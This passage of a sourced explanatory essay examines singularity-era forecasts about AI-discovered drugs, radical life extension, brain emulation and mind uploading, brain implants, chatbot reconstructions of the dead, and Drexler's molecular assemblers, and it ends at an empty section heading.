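As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches of skin. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports two phase 3 trials totalling about 1,800 patients. After 16 weeks, around 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients and Sotyktu in 14%. The FDA will decide on zasocitinib by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

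Zasocitinib works much better than a placebo, but it's a weaker example of AI drug discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target. The company's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so a decision in 2027 would follow about seven years of development.

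Other candidates have failed. Exscientia abandoned a cancer drug, EXS-21546, and BenevolentAI's treatment for dermatitis, BEN-2293, did not work in phase 2a. In 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans of some patients had looked promising after a year, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement. Rentosertib's results cover only 12 weeks, so longer follow-up might not confirm them either.

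### How far trials can shrink

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small benefits take large studies to detect. Covid vaccines worked very well and reached the public in about nine months. He thinks medicine could be transformed in five to ten years if each drug took a year from start to finish and many were in trials at once.

A more recent case supports him. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing therapy made for him alone, about six months after starting work on it. They knew exactly which mutation caused the disease, and his prospects without treatment were so poor that even one patient's improvement was informative.

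But in both cases the outcomes appeared quickly. In Pfizer's vaccine trial, 170 of some 43,000 participants caught Covid within a few months, nearly all of them in the placebo group. The effects of ageing take much longer to appear. Suppose a pill cuts death rates by 20%, and researchers test it on 10,000 people aged 60, half of whom get a placebo. About 1% of people that age die each year. By a standard formula, the researchers would need to record about 630 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, and that would take five to six years. With 100,000 participants it would take about eight months, but only if the pill started working at once. If it slowed the build-up of damage over decades, a short trial would detect very little benefit, however many people took part.

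Researchers can also track new disease instead of deaths, but this still takes years. The proposed TAME trial would test one dose of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, by following 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years and recording when they develop a new age-related disease.

Kurzweil expects computer simulations to take over from clinical trials. He wrote that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators would produce some of the key safety and efficacy data in hours. Simulations may well help researchers choose doses and discard bad candidates. But a simulator that replaced a trial would have to predict effects that nobody has yet observed. Researchers would need real patients to check those predictions, and the first full check would take thirty years for a treatment that people take for that long.

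### Longevity escape velocity in numbers

In Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), Kurzweil starts from the fact that a person who lives through a year today uses up a year of life. Medical progress gives some of it back, and in other interviews he has put the current gain at about four months. If someone has R years left and progress adds g years to that figure every year, the remaining time runs out after:

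R / (1 − g)

The table applies this to a person of 60 with 25 years left.

| Gain per calendar year | Years until the time runs out | Age reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 85 |
| 1 month | 27 | 87 |
| 3 months | 33 | 93 |
| 4 months | 37.5 | 97.5 |
| 6 months | 50 | 110 |
| 11 months | 300 | 360 |
| 12 months | Never | No limit |

Most of the benefit comes as the gain approaches twelve months. Doubling the gain from three months to six adds 17 years to this person's life, while raising it from eleven months to twelve removes the limit on their lifespan. A forecast of escape velocity therefore needs much stronger evidence than a forecast of faster medical progress.

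Life expectancy has historically risen by far less than twelve months a year. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel (2002) tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country led the world at the time. It rose by about three months a year from 1840 to 2000, so a gain of a year per year would be four times the best sustained pace ever recorded. This comparison understates the gap, because it uses life expectancy at birth, which rose largely because fewer children died, while escape velocity concerns adults who are already growing old. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect another 13.9 years in 1950 and 19.6 in 2019, a gain of about one month a year, so progress for this group would have to become twelve times as fast.

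Longevity escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, and Kurzweil told Science Friday that living forever was "not exactly" his claim. People who reached it at 60 would keep the death risk of today's 60-year-olds, about 1% a year, and half of them would die within 69 years. People who reached it at 80 would have a risk of about 5% a year, and half of them would die within 14 years. They would live much longer only if progress kept lowering the risk.

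### Why further gains get harder

From about the age of 30, the risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825:

death rate at age x = death rate at 30 × 2^((x − 30)/8)

The risk is therefore about 16 times as high at 62 as at 30, and about 256 times as high at 94. To keep an ageing person's risk constant, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by 8.3% a year, which would halve them every eight years. The three-month gains of the past correspond to a fall of about 2% a year, and cancer deaths have been falling at the same rate.

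The same formula shows why curing a single disease would add less to life expectancy than most people expect. Halving all death rates would add about eight years, because each person would then have the risk of somebody eight years younger. Curing a disease that caused a quarter of deaths at every age would add only about 3.3 years, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

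Each further eight years of life expectancy requires medicine to halve the remaining death rates, after it has already dealt with the easier causes. In the early twentieth century, doctors could add decades to a life by saving a child from diphtheria. Few children in rich countries now die, so most of the remaining gains have to come from people in their eighties, and a cure typically gives them a few more years.

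Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. He acknowledges that those gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths and that further gains would have to come from slowing ageing. If medicine instead kept curing diseases one at a time, death rates at every age would have to fall to about 1/280 of today's to raise life expectancy from 85 to 150.

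### The slowdown in the longest-lived countries

Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, examined recent gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived populations. They used death records from 1990 to 2019 for Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, and added Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, which is less than a third of escape velocity.

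In the eight longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years over those 29 years, or about 0.22 years per year. Gains slowed in almost every population, with South Korea and Hong Kong the main exceptions. The data end before the pandemic, so Covid does not explain the slowdown. The researchers concluded that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men in any population are likely to live to 100.

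Demographers have set the limit of life expectancy too low before. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not rise above 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed that figure. But the way life expectancy is calculated supports Olshansky and colleagues, because when most deaths happen in old age, the same percentage fall in death rates adds less to life expectancy than it did when many children died.

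A stronger reply from believers in life extension is that all of these trends come from treating separate diseases in people who age at the normal speed, so they can't be used to predict the effect of treatments that slow ageing itself. If a treatment made every stage of ageing take 1.76 times as long, the risk of dying would double every 14 years instead of every eight, and life expectancy would rise from 85 to 150 without a separate cure for each disease. Olshansky and colleagues accept this, since they call radical life extension implausible "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". The biologist Steven Austad expects such treatments, and in 2000 he bet Olshansky that somebody then alive would reach 150. The two sides disagree about whether these treatments will work in people.

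### Treatments that slow ageing in animals

Several treatments lengthen the lives of mice. The best tested is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that mice lived longer even when they first received it at 600 days old, roughly like age 60 in a person. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In 2024 another team blocked IL-11, a protein that promotes inflammation, in middle-aged mice and lengthened their median lifespan by more than 20%.

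These gains may not carry over to people. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that delays tumours can lengthen their lives without slowing ageing in general. Long-lived animals may also respond less. Restricted diets reliably lengthen the lives of many mice, but of two long studies in rhesus monkeys, one found that the diets lengthened life and the other did not. PEARL, a year-long trial of low-dose rapamycin in people, found no significant change in its main measure, the fat around the internal organs. The trial was too short and small to measure lifespan.

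Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory found four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its original type and can form a tumour. Researchers therefore switch the genes on only briefly, or leave one of them out, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the genes to restore some vision in mice with damaged optic nerves.

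A 2024 study of very old mice is often quoted because the same three genes increased their median remaining lifespan by 109%. The mice were already 124 weeks old, and the treated ones lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 for the untreated ones. Their total lifespan increased by about 7%.

In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that the FDA had cleared the first human trial of this approach. In the phase 1 safety study, a harmless virus carries the three genes into the eyes of patients with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve, and an antibiotic switches the genes on. Success would be good news for people losing their sight, and evidence that reprogramming can be safe in one small organ. To rejuvenate a whole body, doctors would have to get the genes into most of its tissues, at the right dose in each, and keep the cancer risk low enough for healthy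 people to accept.

### De Grey's repair programme

Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist turned gerontologist, popularized the idea of escape velocity in 2004. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), divides ageing into seven kinds of damage, with a proposed repair for each. The damage includes lost cells, mutations in mitochondria, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. He argues that doctors could repair the body periodically without fully understanding how the damage arises, just as a mechanic can keep an old car running without slowing its wear. The first therapies would only have to add a few decades, because patients would then live to receive better ones.

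In 2005, 28 researchers on ageing rejected the programme in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They argued that each of its proposals was extremely optimistic given the state of knowledge, and that none had lengthened the life of any organism. De Grey answered in the same journal that life extension draws on fields outside their expertise. He has also argued that testing the repairs one at a time is unfair, because an animal cured of one kind of damage still dies of the others. This is sensible, but it makes the programme hard to refute until all the repairs have been developed.

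*Technology Review* then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". In 2006 the judges decided that nobody had succeeded. This was a very low standard for SENS to meet, and the judges did not endorse the programme.

One of the seven repairs, removing cells that have stopped dividing but do not die, has since made progress. These cells accumulate with age and inflame the tissue around them. In 2016 researchers reported that genetically modified mice lived longer when a drug cleared the cells, which weakens the critics' claim that none of the repairs could lengthen life. In the first substantial test in people, reported in 2020, Unity Biotechnology's drug for removing such cells from arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a placebo.

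### Ageing clocks

Faster progress would require a way to tell whether a treatment slows ageing without waiting for people to die. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important thing missing. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, proteins in the blood or other measurements. Insilico Medicine says six such clocks showed a consistent fall in biological age in patients who took rentosertib.

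The result is interesting because Insilico has long presented the drug as a possible treatment for ageing as well as for lung disease. But an ageing clock is trained on people who are ageing normally, and a drug can change what the clock measures without changing how long anyone lives. For example, a drug that reduces inflammation might lower a sick patient's estimated age only because the patient is less sick.

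Researchers can partly test the clocks on stored blood from old trials, where they already know who lived longer. No such samples exist for treatments that slow human ageing, because no trial of one has succeeded. Researchers would first have to show that people whose clocks had slowed lived longer, which would take about as long as the trials the clocks are meant to replace.

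## Uploading minds, merging with machines and reviving the dead

Some proponents of the singularity expect people to outlive their bodies. Ray Kurzweil predicts that engineers will be able to copy human minds into computers by 2040, that living people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud, and that software will bring back something of the dead. There is a detailed engineering plan for copying minds, and researchers have carried out parts of it on small animals.

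### Scan, interpret, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides uploading a mind into three steps: scanning a particular brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running the model on a computer.

To scan a brain, researchers would have to preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice. Experts at a workshop in 2007 thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. To interpret the images, software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses (the contacts through which neurons pass signals), identify its type and estimate how strongly it responds to its inputs. The simulation would need equations for all these parts, a computer with enough memory to hold them, and a simulated body and surroundings for the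 brain to interact with.

The plan does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. If engineers copy the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts interact, the thinking should follow. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that this is feasible only if the brain has a level below which finer detail does not matter. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what it does with its bits, without modelling the electrons in its circuits. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the equivalent level in the brain lies between the firing of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought that emulations might have to include the states of individual protein complexes, at least at first.

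### From the worm to the mouse

The scanning step has advanced furthest. In 1986 biologists published the first connectome, or wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. It took them 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. In 2024 a large collaboration completed a map of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

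Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. The largest, published in 2025, is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Most of the figures in the table come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the field's progress since the 2008 plan.

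| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded at once in a living animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
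| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients only |

A human brain, at about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, is about 1.4 million times as large as the mouse sample. The largest mapped volume would have to double a little over 20 times to reach that size. To meet Kurzweil's date of 2040, it would have to double about every nine months from 2025. Projects now under way aim for 10 cubic millimetres, just over three doublings.

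Price is another obstacle, though it has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's diagram cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron it would cost $86 billion, which a coalition of governments could conceivably pay. The images alone would fill at least 2 zettabytes before compression, or 2 billion one-terabyte drives.

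AI has already made mapping cheaper by doing most of the tracing that people once did by hand. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that checking it by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the 2025 report, now estimates that the whole job would take about five years and cost $100 million. It attributes the reduction to a new AI tracing tool, a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, and protein labels that give each neuron its own colour. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet.

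The simulation step is less of a problem than it looks. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used databases of cell types and typical connections, so the model represents a generic mouse and contains no particular mouse's memories. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

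### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Researchers have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans for forty years but still cannot emulate the animal. Their best models reproduce its zigzag crawl and some simple responses to its surroundings, but not its full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm. Brain size does not explain the difficulty, since the worm has only 300 neurons.

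A connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not the strength of the signal that passes through them. Modellers usually assume that more contacts mean a stronger effect. If neuron A makes ten contacts with neuron C and neuron B makes five, a model based on counting would give A twice B's influence. But if each of B's contacts were three times as strong, because C had more receptors there, B would have one and a half times A's influence. Electron microscopes reveal very little about receptors, so the two cases could look the same in the scan.

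Neurons also release substances that drift to cells they do not touch, and the wiring diagram does not show these connections. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind. In 2023 a team activated the worm's head neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because of these substances.

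How a brain learns is even harder to read from a scan, because a scan captures the brain at one moment. To keep learning, an emulation also needs the rules by which each synapse strengthens or weakens with use. Those rules depend on proteins inside the cell and on chemical signals such as dopamine. Without the rules, an upload might remember its past but be unable to form new memories.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain before they scan it. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it depends on rules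 learned in a fly also holding in a person.

Uploading the brain alone may not be enough either. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. Much of the coordination seems to happen in local circuits throughout the body.

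### The fly upload of March 2026

In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating. The fly's brain is a published model of the 2024 connectome, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. As Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains, the model gives all neurons the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for every cell.

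The model has scientific value. When its builders switched on the virtual fly's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the feeding tube, as it does in a live fly. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part. The builders tested those predictions by using light to activate the same cells in living flies, and some were right and others wrong.

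However, much of what the video shows comes from outside the simulated brain. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems explains that the leg movements come from separate software that imitates how real flies walk, which the company took from an existing model of the fly's body and modified slightly. The simulated brain steers that software through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these few neurons affects turning or speed. The visual system runs but has little influence on the fly's behavior, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

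That account is much more modest than the announcement. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) quotes neuroscientists at Harvard and the University of Montreal who found the company's evidence insufficient. After the release of the male fly's connectome in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

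Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a stricter test, in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. No emulation has passed it. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons are possible within a decade, at a cost of a few hundred million dollars each.

Forecasts for emulating a human brain are longer and vaguer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that it will happen, but probably not for a few decades. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of it before 2064, if it is feasible. Neither forecast assumes a superintelligence. A superintelligence could probably speed up the tracing and modelling a great deal, but it would still need microscopes to collect the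 data and living animals to check the results.

### Whether a preserved brain keeps its memories

Some people pay to have their brains preserved after death, hoping that later technology will read them. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists whether this could work for a well-preserved brain, which technicians fix with chemicals before cooling. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was about 40% that somebody could build an emulation from a preserved brain without having recorded its activity in life.

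Neuroscientists' typical estimate of the chance that brain preservation would work is 41%, but *How likely is brain preservation to work* reports that their answers cluster around 10% and 75%, with relatively few close to even odds. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* reports that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses. They did not agree on which physical features of a synapse would have to be preserved and measured.

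The survey shows that brain preservation is a respectable scientific question. It is weaker evidence that preservation will work, because the respondents judged what is possible in principle, and nobody has ever read a memory from a dead brain. Two of its authors also have a stake in the subject, as Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of brain preservation and Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to it.

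### Whether the upload would be the same person

David Chalmers, whose argument for superintelligence appeared earlier, asked in the same 2010 paper whether a person would survive being uploaded, even if the upload talked, joked and remembered like the original. His best case for survival is gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a patient's brain each month with electronic parts that do exactly what the old neurons did. The patient stays awake and notices nothing, and after 100 months the brain is entirely electronic. It is hard to believe that replacing 1% would end one person's life and start another's, and if the patient survives every step, the patient survives the whole process.

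Chalmers then imagines replacing the parts of the brain faster. If the process is safe with a month between steps, it should also be safe with a day or a second between them, since the parts and their order are the same. A quick replacement is then not very different from scanning a brain, destroying it and starting the copy.

A known weakness of this reasoning is that small steps can add up to a change in kind, even if nobody can say at which step it happened. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, for example, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain.

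One objection to uploading is that it only makes a copy of the person. Suppose a scanner reads a woman's brain without damaging it, and the upload starts running while she is still alive. She and the upload now have different experiences, so they are two people, and she would hardly agree to be killed just because the upload is running. If the upload is someone else while she lives, killing her cannot turn it into her. On this view, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person and creates someone else with the same memories.

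Chalmers saw force in both arguments and did not claim to have settled the matter. In a 2009 talk that the journalist Carl Zimmer described, he recommended uploading "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout". For people who die first, he suggested that waking each morning may already be like the start of a new person, in which case a reconstruction from a scan would be as good as ordinary survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued from similar cases that it is enough for someone in the future to have the right continuity with a person's memories and character, and that strict identity is not what matters in survival. On that view, the woman in the chair has two successors, and there is no deep answer to which one is really her.

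No experiment could decide between these views, because everyone in the dispute can agree on what the upload says and does. The choice still matters in practice, because existing methods of mapping a brain at this level of detail work on dead, sliced tissue and so could produce only the kind of upload that the copy objection targets. Gradual replacement would need devices that can take over from living neurons one by one, and nobody knows how to build them.

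### Whether a simulation would be conscious

An upload that felt nothing would be no use to a person hoping to live on. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious, and he again argues from gradual replacement. If surgeons gradually replaced a patient's neurons with electronic parts that did the same job, the patient would keep behaving normally and reporting normal experiences. If consciousness vanished, it would have to disappear suddenly when surgeons replaced one small part, or fade while the patient went on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain.

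John Searle replied to arguments of this kind that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. He held that consciousness depends on the biological powers of the brain, as digestion depends on those of the stomach, and that a program only manipulates symbols. Defenders of uploading answer that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. Neither example settles whether simulating a brain would reproduce consciousness.

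The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a more specific objection. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect each other. An ordinary computer passes its work through a few processors, whatever program it runs, so it would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect emulation of a brain. A machine with physical connections like the brain's could be conscious. Supporters can accept the outcome that Chalmers finds implausible. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, but if it is right, whether an upload is a person would depend on its hardware.

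Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not help, because an accurate upload reproduces whatever causes a person to say "I am conscious" and so will say it whether or not it is true. People already disagree about the virtual fly. Eon's chief executive said his company believes it is conscious in a limited way, while Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious.

### Brain implants and the link to the cloud

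Kurzweil would rather extend the brain with machines than copy it. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to extra layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. A person's thinking would then spread gradually into the machine, until the biological part was a small share of the whole. As a form of gradual replacement, this would partly avoid the copy objection.

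Implants work in people, mainly by restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. When Zimmer toured laboratories around 2010, about 30,000 people had electrodes in their brains to ease Parkinson's disease, and researchers had begun trials of implants that let paralysed people move a computer cursor.

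Progress since then has been fastest in reading signals out of the brain. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a paralysing nerve disease, at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode another patient's attempted speech at about 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put a device with 1,024 electrodes into its first patient in January 2024. He could soon play chess and browse the web by thought, although many of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks.

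Today's brain implants are transformative for a person who cannot speak. They would slow down a healthy person, who already talks at about 150 words a minute and can read an AI system's answer faster than that. An implant with 1,024 electrodes has one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Each electrode can pick up signals from several neurons, but the implant still records only a tiny fraction of the total.

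Writing information into the brain has gone much more slowly. Implants in the visual cortex let blind volunteers see patterns made of spots of light. In 2018 American researchers raised epilepsy patients' scores on memory tests by about a third by stimulating the hippocampus with patterns based on the patients' earlier brain activity. The stimulation helped patients remember what they had just seen, but no implant has given anyone a fact or skill they had not learned.

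Adding layers of neocortex in the cloud would require a link that can read from and write to a vast number of neurons. Their code differs from one brain to the next, and researchers can read only fragments of it. A simpler link that let a person silently send a question and hear the answer may be much closer. It would be a faster way of using a computer, but it would not extend the user's mind into the cloud.

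### Rebuilding the dead from their records

Kurzweil has a personal interest in reviving the dead. His father Fredric, a conductor and composer, died in 1970, and Kurzweil kept boxes of his letters, essays and music. He and his daughter Amy built a chatbot that answered questions by selecting passages from Fredric's writing. In 2016 the programmer Eugenia Kuyda released a chatbot that she had trained on thousands of text messages from a friend who had died in a road accident. A current language model can produce new sentences in a dead person's style from much less material.

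Zanichelli and colleagues use a model trained on a person's diary to explain how a simulation differs from an emulation. A simulation matches a person's output, whereas an emulation also reproduces the processes that caused it. The diary model is a simulation that reproduces patterns in the person's writing, including favourite phrases, opinions, jokes and repeated stories. If somebody asks it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible one. An emulation would recall the holiday or say that it had forgotten.

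By a rough calculation, a person's writing contains far less information than their brain could hold. Someone who leaves a million words, about ten long books, leaves around 10 million bits, at ten bits a word. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so if each stored only one bit, it would hold ten million times as much as the writing. Much of that may have nothing to do with character. A language model can also fill in what people have in common, which is why the imitation can be so convincing, but it cannot recover what was peculiar to one person and never written down.

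More intelligence would not solve this problem. Suppose a woman would have written exactly the same letters after either of two different childhoods. Nobody, however intelligent, could tell from the letters alone which childhood she had. Photographs, medical records, DNA and the memories of relatives would rule out some possibilities, but no record can bring back a thought that she told no one and that influenced nothing she left behind. Physicists generally hold that information is never strictly destroyed, but after a cremation, the information that was in the brain is spread through smoke and heat that nobody could collect and measure.

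The main difference between a preserved brain and a box of letters is that the brain may still contain the person's memories, while the letters contain only what the person wrote in them. About half of the neuroscientists surveyed put the chance that the memories survive in the brain at 41% or more. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalized Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart. A chatbot might pass it with a grieving family, since relatives can check only the memories they share.

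## Molecular assemblers and medical nanorobots

Kurzweil's robots for the bloodstream and brain would each need sensors, a motor and a computer in a body no larger than a blood cell. No existing factory can make such a machine, but Kurzweil expects molecular assemblers to do so. These are hypothetical machines that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules one at a time under programmed control. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed them in the 1980s, and scientists still disagree about whether they could work.

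### Drexler's machine

Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could build complex objects by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. An assembler would work like a factory robot shrunk to molecular size. Its arm would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece until a bond formed, then fetch the next one. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his claim in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern".

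A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Richard Smalley, Drexler's main critic, calculated that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of product. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers copy themselves. He imagined one with a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second, so it could build a copy in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours of doubling, there would be 68 billion. He also warned that such replicators could threaten life on Earth.

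In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler worked out the physics in much more detail, including how stiff an arm would have to be to hold its position despite the jostling caused by heat. The book describes a factory in which conveyors carry molecules to arms about 100 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and larger machines join the resulting parts into bigger ones. The factory could build another factory, but none of its machines would move about freely. By 2004 Drexler was recommending desktop factories of this kind over microscopic self-replicating machines.

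### What Kurzweil needs assemblers for

Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment, overcome disease and lengthen life. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he also described tiny robots that would keep people thin whatever they ate and let them change their bodies at will. Similar robots would connect brains to the cloud, and molecular factories would make goods for little more than the price of raw materials.

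The most detailed medical design is the respirocyte, which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas described in 1998. It is an artificial red blood cell in the form of a diamond-like sphere, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that stores oxygen under high pressure. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Each respirocyte would contain about 18 billion atoms, and a dose would contain about five trillion respirocytes.

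Some of Kurzweil's promises could come true without assemblers, since drugs, gene therapies and engineered cells can also fight disease. But nobody has proposed another way to make trillions of respirocytes.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and all of them move during the reaction. Smalley reasoned that an assembler would need a finger to control each atom. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger might not come off.

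Drexler answered in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces it and the three letters that followed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes speed up specific reactions without fingers, as do ribosomes, the molecular machines that make a cell's proteins, when they join amino acids in a programmed order. During a reaction, atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the whole molecule.

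Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work only in water and cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together without a liquid, and accurate positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. With well-chosen ingredients, he expected an arm to perform about a million reactions a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and expected the reactions that worked reliably to form only "a very, very short list".

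The objection about fingers fails, because ribosomes build complicated products without controlling every atom separately. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse that part of Smalley's argument.

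Yet the ribosome is weaker evidence for assemblers than Drexler needed. It makes one kind of bond, and the flexible chains it produces fold by themselves. That is no evidence that a machine could build rigid diamond parts. Only experiments could establish how long Smalley's list was, and neither man cited any that did.

### The 2006 assessment

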